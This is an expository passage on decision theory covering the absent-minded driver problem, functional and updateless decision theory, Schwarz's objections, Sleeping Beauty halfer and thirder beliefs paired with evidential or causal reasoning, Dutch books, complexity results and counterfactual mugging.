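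Choosing separately for each observation can hurt even a lone driver if he has two possible observations. Suppose the payoffs are again 1 for the first exit, 0 for the second exit and 2 for the motel, but one intersection now has a red sign and the other a blue sign, with a coin toss deciding which comes first. Continuing at both colours earns 2, exiting at both earns 1, and continuing at only one earns an average of 1/2. Because red and blue are different observations, the formula has a separate variable for each. Suppose nothing in the graph links these variables, and the driver expects to exit at blue. At red, exiting is then worth 1 and continuing 1/2, so he exits. The same reasoning makes him exit at blue if he expects to exit at red. His expectations are correct, but he earns 1 when he could have earned 2. Without the signs, the same formula would have him continue and earn 2.

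The signs therefore make him worse off, although he could ignore them. This is a problem for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that functional decision theorists "do not assign negative expected value to information". The claim holds only in the policy version, in which the driver compares all the ways of responding to the two colours and chooses to continue at both.

### Schwarz's objection

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a journal and recommended major revisions. After the editors rejected it, he published his criticisms in *On Functional Decision Theory*. The FDT paper's main argument is that agents who follow FDT end up better off, and he objected that this depends on which agents are compared. Suppose a man can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and is certain never to face such a choice again. Under FDT, he should refuse, because a blackmailer who could foresee a refusal would probably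 have left him alone. But among people who are already being blackmailed, those who pay do far better. Similarly, in Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, among people who can see the million dollars, those who take both boxes leave with $1,000 more.

FDT scores higher only if the comparison also counts how often each type of agent gets into each situation. Schwarz accepted that an engineer could sensibly use this measure when deciding what kind of agent to build, but he denied that it makes refusing to pay the $1 rational. He also doubted that FDT would always score highest even by this measure, since someone might set out to punish agents for using it.

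Yudkowsky and Soares answer the last point by regarding a problem as unfair if it rewards or punishes agents for how they decide, rather than for what they decide. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice, so anyone can get the million by predictably taking one box. Their best reply to the larger objection is that a CDT agent, given the chance early enough, would pay to bind itself to the choice that FDT recommends. CDT thus recommends against its own later use, and they argue that if it is rational to bind oneself, it is also rational to act as though one had. Some causal decision theorists accept that a rational agent may want to bind itself, so this does not settle the matter, but it does show that Schwarz cannot treat the score at the moment of choice as the only natural one. The disagreement is close to the one Piccione and Rubinstein described, between keeping to the best plan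 and doing what looks best now.

Schwarz also gave an example in which FDT seems to do badly by either measure. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, he would probably not exist. He values existing, so under FDT he should have children. Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim that FDT performs better to problems where the outcome depends only on the agent's own actual and counterfactual behaviour, so they could exclude this case, but that would not make FDT's recommendation any better.

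The absent-minded driver is a much easier case for FDT. The blackmailed man gives up something real for the sake of situations he is not in, and the son acts for the sake of a decision his father has already made. The driver's two intersections are on the same road, and he makes both choices himself. When he continues with probability 2/3, he benefits on the trips he actually takes.

Schwarz's more technical complaint is about supposing that F has a different output. What a fixed function returns on a fixed input is a mathematical fact, so all but one of the suppositions that an FDT agent compares are mathematically impossible. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. From the false supposition that FDT recommends taking both boxes, it follows that the second box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that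 they have no general method for working out what follows from such a supposition, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. Schwarz asks why the agent could not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who makes a certain choice in the problem at hand, which is possible. This is enough for the driver, since supposing that he is someone who continues with probability p already leads to the planner's calculation.

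## Whether an agent that updates can do as well

A driver who follows evidential decision theory (EDT), which rates an act by how good it would be to learn that one had done it, can suppose that he is the kind of person who continues with probability p. He can also form a belief about which intersection he is at, though a UDT agent never needs one, and treat his choice there as evidence of his choice at the other. This reasoning leads him to continue with probability 2/3, but only under one of the two standard rules for dividing belief between the intersections. Under that rule, the driver problem gives no reason to stop updating on what one observes.

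### Pairing a belief with a decision theory

Philosophers know the two rules from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it, and wake her again on Tuesday. Thirders hold that on waking she should give heads a probability of 1/3, since over many runs only a third of wakings follow heads. Halfers hold that it should stay at 1/2, since she knew all along that they would wake her. The driver is in the same position, with taking the first exit in place of heads. A thirder driver gives being at the first intersection a probability α of 1/(1 + p), and a halfer gives it 1 − p/2.

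Suppose he follows EDT and is a thirder. He expects to use the same p at both intersections, so the trip is worth 4p − 3p² to him if he is at the first and 4 − 3p if he is at the second. Weighted by α, this comes to

(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p),

which is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. The numerator is twice the payoff he would have computed in the bar, and it peaks at 2/3. But he also divides by 1 + p, and he can shrink that divisor by continuing less often. He thinks he is getting 1.67, and over many trips he averages 1.275 instead of 1.333. Wlodek Rabinowicz had considered this formula in an appendix to *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003), six years before pengvado reached the same number on LessWrong.

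Schwarz subtitled his 2008 draft "no paradox for halfers". Every trip reaches an intersection, so a halfer who arrives at one does not change his probabilities for the three outcomes. If he also follows EDT, he values p at 4p(1 − p) + p², as he did in the bar, and chooses 2/3.

An easy mistake here is to put the halfer's α into Piccione and Rubinstein's formula. With α = 1 − p/2, the result is 6p − 6.5p² + 1.5p³, which peaks at about 0.577. This is wrong because the formula values the first intersection as if a driver there continues with probability p. The halfer rule assigns the first intersection all the probability of a trip that ends at the first exit, but only half the probability of a longer trip. A driver at the first intersection should therefore expect to continue with probability (p/2)/(1 − p/2), or p/(2 − p). Each intersection then contributes (p/2)(4 − 3p), so the total is 4p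 − 3p².

The correlation between location and outcome is itself uncomfortable. Suppose the driver has a coin that lands on "continue" two times in three. If a passer-by tells him before he tosses it that this is the first intersection, he must give "continue" a probability of only 1/2. Halfers who follow the philosopher David Lewis accept this. Double halfers instead apply the rule again once they know the location and return to 2/3, which means giving up the usual way of revising a probability.

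Causal decision theory (CDT) reverses the pattern. A causal driver takes his probability q of continuing at the other intersection as fixed, so his choice doesn't affect the divisor 1 + q, and 2/3 is stable for him if he is a thirder. If he is a halfer, he gains from continuing more often whenever 4 − 6.5q + 1.5q² is positive, so he settles at about 0.743. But in Schwarz's draft the halfer's correlation also applies to the coin the driver is about to toss. Then, for any coin, either continuing for certain or exiting for certain does better, so no policy is stable. *Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, a post on Schwarz's blog, likewise describes a reading of the problem that stays unstable even when the driver can randomise.

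| Decision theory | Location belief | Policy (p) | Average per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | halfer | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT | thirder | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT | halfer | 0.743 | 1.316 |
| EDT | thirder | 0.528 | 1.275 |

Schwarz (2015) argues in *Lost memories and useless coins* that all four combinations lead to different solutions, even though the table lists 2/3 twice. The evidential halfer strictly prefers 2/3 to every other policy, while the causal thirder must already expect 2/3 and is then indifferent among all policies. They differ more without a coin, because an evidential driver then continues, whichever rule he uses, while a causal driver has no stable plan.

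### Bets and the defence of 0.53

The philosopher R. A. Briggs argued in 2010 that the same two pairings also do well in Sleeping Beauty, because they protect Beauty from a Dutch book, a set of bets that she accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. Suppose that at each waking she can take a bet that wins $11 if the coin landed heads and loses $10 if it landed tails. A causal halfer considers only the current bet, values it at 50 cents and accepts. An evidential halfer reasons that if she accepts now she accepts at every waking, so tails would cost her $20, and she refuses. The bookmaker also offers a bet on Sunday that loses $15 on heads and wins $16 on tails. The causal halfer takes that too, and loses $4 overall however the coin lands. An evidential thirder can be Dutch-booked in a similar way, because she counts the second waking twice, once in her belief and once in her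 payoff.

Milano and Perea (2023), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, use an argument of this kind to defend 0.53. They object to the usual premise that the driver learns nothing on the road. They divide each of the three possible trips into two equally likely periods, which gives six possibilities. In one of these, the driver took the first exit and is already in the disaster area in the second period. Seeing an intersection rules that possibility out. Ordinary Bayesian updating then halves the weight of the trip to the disaster area relative to the other two, and the driver's expected payoff again becomes (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). Milano and Perea thus reach the evidential thirder's answer without assuming EDT.

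They also prove a theorem about a driver who takes one bet in the bar and is offered another at each intersection, both on whether he avoids the disaster area. He is safe from a sure loss exactly when his odds of avoiding it are twice as high on the road as in the bar. For p = 2/3, his probability has to rise from 2/3 to 4/5. A driver who leaves it at 2/3 will take a bar bet that wins 19 if he avoids the disaster area and loses 37 otherwise, and then a road bet that loses 10 if he avoids it and wins 21 otherwise. He loses 1 overall if he gets past the first exit, because he takes the road bet twice, and 16 if he doesn't.

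The theorem is sound, but it does not support 0.53. Milano and Perea have the driver value each road bet by itself, reasoning that he has no immediate control over his betting at the other intersection. When he chooses p, however, they let him choose for both intersections at once. If he held the other intersection fixed when choosing p too, 2/3 would be stable. If he instead chose his bets for both intersections at once, the halfer in the example would foresee taking the road bet twice and would turn it down. The theorem favours the thirder belief for a driver who judges acts one at a time, and such a driver has no reason to change p from 2/3.

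A driver who does move to 0.53 can also be exploited more crudely, by charging him to switch coins, as Schwarz remarked in his draft. In the bar, being bound to 2/3 is worth about 0.058 more to him than being left to his later judgment, and on the road, being released is worth about 0.070. Unless he foresees the second offer, he will pay 0.05 to be bound and another 0.05 to be released, and then drive as he would have driven anyway. Milano and Perea accept that he cannot rationally commit himself in advance, since he would regret 2/3 on the road and 0.53 looks worse from the bar. They would have him pick 2/3 only if he could not change it later, when he is in effect a passenger. This seems a lot to accept for a conclusion that depends on giving each trip two equal periods. As they note, the answer returns to 2/3 if all the weight of the shortest trip is put on its first period, the only one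 in which the driver has a choice to make.

Their paper also models a driver who may fail to notice an exit and drive past it. He is unsure whether this will happen at the first exit, the second, both or neither. When he sees an exit, he learns that he has not missed both. This does not change his choice, because if he had missed both he would have ended at the motel whatever he planned. He therefore acts as he planned, though this is a different problem from the original one.

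Both of the beliefs that lead to 2/3 have problems. Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, constructs a Dutch book against evidential agents, whether they are halfers or thirders. The argument assumes that an act is evidence about what one would do in symmetric situations that look different, such as waking in a room of another colour. Conitzer (2016) argues against the halfer rule directly, using a case in which Beauty wakes on both days and each day sees the result of that day's coin toss. If she sees heads, then under the rule she learns only that at least one coin landed heads, and her probability that the two coins match drops to 1/3. It also drops to 1/3 if she sees tails. So on Sunday she gives a match a probability of 1/2 while knowing that she will soon give it 1/3.

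The philosophical dispute is still open. Schwarz now traces it to whether rational belief has rules that link one moment to the next. If it does, according to *The Wednesday Sleeping Beauty Problem*, halfing is the most plausible view, and if not, thirding follows. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, replies with a Beauty who dreams. Her probability of heads is 1/2 in the dream, and being woken today counts against heads, so Lewis's followers cannot keep it at 1/2 once she wakes. Spohn (2025), in *The Puzzle of the Absent-Minded Driver is Not about Absent-Mindedness*, holds that the puzzle concerns beliefs about where or when one is and that forgetting is incidental. In his view, a symmetry principle connecting those beliefs with beliefs about the whole trip is enough for the usual solution. A driver who follows the best policy doesn't need to settle any of this, and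 no bookmaker can guarantee him a loss, because refusing every bet is one of the policies he compares.

### Larger problems

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, by Emanuel Tewolde, Caspar Oesterheld, Vincent Conitzer and Paul Goldberg, studies the two successful pairings in every finite problem with one decision maker and imperfect recall. Each pairing gives a test, which a policy passes if an agent using that pairing never wants to depart from the policy. The best plan always passes both tests. It passes the evidential halfer's test because nothing he does at an information set can affect whether he gets there for the first time. He therefore compares his options over a fixed set of trips, and whatever improves his average over those trips also improves the plan.

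Worse policies can pass too. With payoffs of 1, 0 and 2, a causal thirder may be stuck with always exiting, while an evidential halfer sees that he should always continue. But with the red and blue signs that left the FDT driver worse off, the evidential halfer can be stuck as well. He avoids this only if he chooses a whole policy, as in UDT1.1, or treats his choice at red as evidence about his choice at blue, the assumption that Conitzer's Dutch book exploits.

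*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to several players. Every Nash equilibrium, in which each player's whole strategy is the best reply to the others, passes the evidential test, and every policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal one. The two tests coincide when nobody is absentminded. When each player has only one information set, as the driver does, only Nash equilibria pass the evidential test, so with a single player only the best plan passes.

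The stronger guarantee takes more computation. Finding the best plan is NP-hard, and so is finding a policy that passes the evidential test, so no efficient method exists for either in general unless P = NP. A causal driver's payoff is linear in his present choice, so he only needs to check the pure acts. An evidential driver also has to check mixtures. If his policy is to always continue, switching to always exiting is no improvement, but switching to continuing with probability 2/3 is. Finding a policy that passes the causal test is complete for CLS, the class of problems solvable by gradient descent, which follows a function's slope downward until it levels off. Computer scientists know of no efficient method for that class either, but they do not expect it to be as hard as the NP-hard problems.

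### Students on the road

People changed their plans in an experiment reported by Levati, Uhl and Zultan (2013) in *Imperfect recall and time inconsistencies*. 144 students in Jena chose the mix of "exit" and "continue" balls in an urn of 100, and a computer drew from the urn at each intersection. The students first chose one mix for each road map. Later they saw every map twice, scattered among 144 decisions so that few could tell a first showing from a second. In the ten versions that should produce the paradox, the average probability of continuing fell to 69% of the planned figure. In treatments where chance decided which showing counted as the first intersection, it fell to 85% of the planned figure.

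One version used the driver's payoffs multiplied by ten. In one group, the students planned to continue with probability 0.78 but chose 0.44 on the road. They chose 0.84 when they guessed they were at the first intersection and 0.32 when they guessed the second. Even students whose guess could be no better than a coin toss acted on it to some degree. This looks more like picking a location and treating it as known than like reasoning carefully from α. The figures also can't be compared directly with 0.53, because the students made a second choice even after exiting, so half of their decisions were at the first intersection whatever they chose.

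### Where updating does lose

A halfer who follows EDT can do as well as the planner because the driver was certain to reach an intersection, so observing that he is at one rules out no possible trip. Updating in the ordinary sense means discarding the worlds that conflict with the evidence. Here there are none to discard, so the problem cannot show that discarding worlds is a mistake.

Counterfactual mugging can motivate updateless decision theory, because an agent who updates does worse in it. Before the coin toss, a disposition to pay the $100 after losing has an expected value of $4,950. But an agent who updates on having lost refuses to pay, whether he follows CDT or EDT and whether he is a halfer or a thirder.

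Updating hurts the agent in the mugging because his payoff in the world he has ruled out depends on what he does in this one. By contrast, if a landslide might have closed the road before the first intersection, a driver who finds it open could forget about the landslide and lose nothing, because his choice doesn't affect his payoff in the world where the road is closed.

An agent who updates can still have reason to pay in the mugging if the predictor works by running a perfect simulation of him, in which he also sees that he has lost. He then cannot tell whether he is the real agent in the losing world or the simulated one in the winning world. Both worlds remain possible, as both kinds of trip do for the driver, so an evidential halfer who cares about the real money pays. An argument for updatelessness has to rest on cases where there is no simulated agent he could be, such as when the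 predictor works from a brain scan or a record of past behaviour.

### Second thoughts and commitment

Dai has become less confident in UDT. In 2023 he wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* that he was "really not sure at this point whether UDT is even on the right track". The theory had looked like a clear advance because it seemed to solve several puzzles at once. He had not expected its open problems to remain unsolved for so long.

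One of them concerns the halfers and thirders. UDT treats what people usually regard as different ways of reasoning about one's location as different preferences. Dai asked whether that is right and where such preferences would come from. A related problem is that people care about themselves in particular. Someone about to be copied may care equally about both future copies, yet each copy may afterwards care mainly about itself. UDT avoids this conflict by assuming that the agent has no such self-centred values. The difficulty doesn't arise in the driver problem, because the driver is the same person at both intersections and collects a single payoff.

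Dai also described a population of mostly UDT agents and a few CDT agents, paired at random for a single prisoner's dilemma without knowing which type their partner is. The UDT agents cooperate because their partner is probably like them, while the CDT agents defect and get higher payoffs. A CDT agent in that population has no reason to become a UDT agent, which weakens the claim that UDT is an improvement by CDT's own standards. A commenter working on a mathematical theory of agents answered that later results had supported the intuition behind UDT, though not any existing formal version. Dai replied that he was reluctant to lower by very much his probability that UDT was a wrong turn.

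A more modest view is that following the plan is a matter of commitment and not a new theory of rational choice. Everyone can agree that the driver should bind himself to 2/3 while in the bar, if he is able to, and that someone who expects a counterfactual mugging should bind himself to pay. This can be generalised into a standing resolution to do whatever it would have been best to bind oneself to do beforehand. A person who keeps this resolution will act much as a UDT agent does, without having to maintain that handing over the $100 is rational once the coin has landed. Edward McClennen's resolute choice and Christopher Meacham's cohesive decision theory are similar ideas in academic philosophy, though both present keeping to the plan as rational.

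A case from William MacAskill illustrates the difference. A predictor puts a bomb in the left of two boxes if it predicts that you will take the right one. It errs once in a trillion trillion times. Taking the right box costs a small sum, and you can see a bomb in the left one. FDT still recommends the left box, even though taking it will kill you, because someone with that policy almost never meets a bomb. On the commitment view, the policy may have been worth adopting, but taking the left box is still a terrible thing to do. The view is less helpful to someone who first hears of the predictor when the bomb is already in front of him. He made no resolution, and we would need the kind of argument UDT was meant to supply to show that he should act as though he had.
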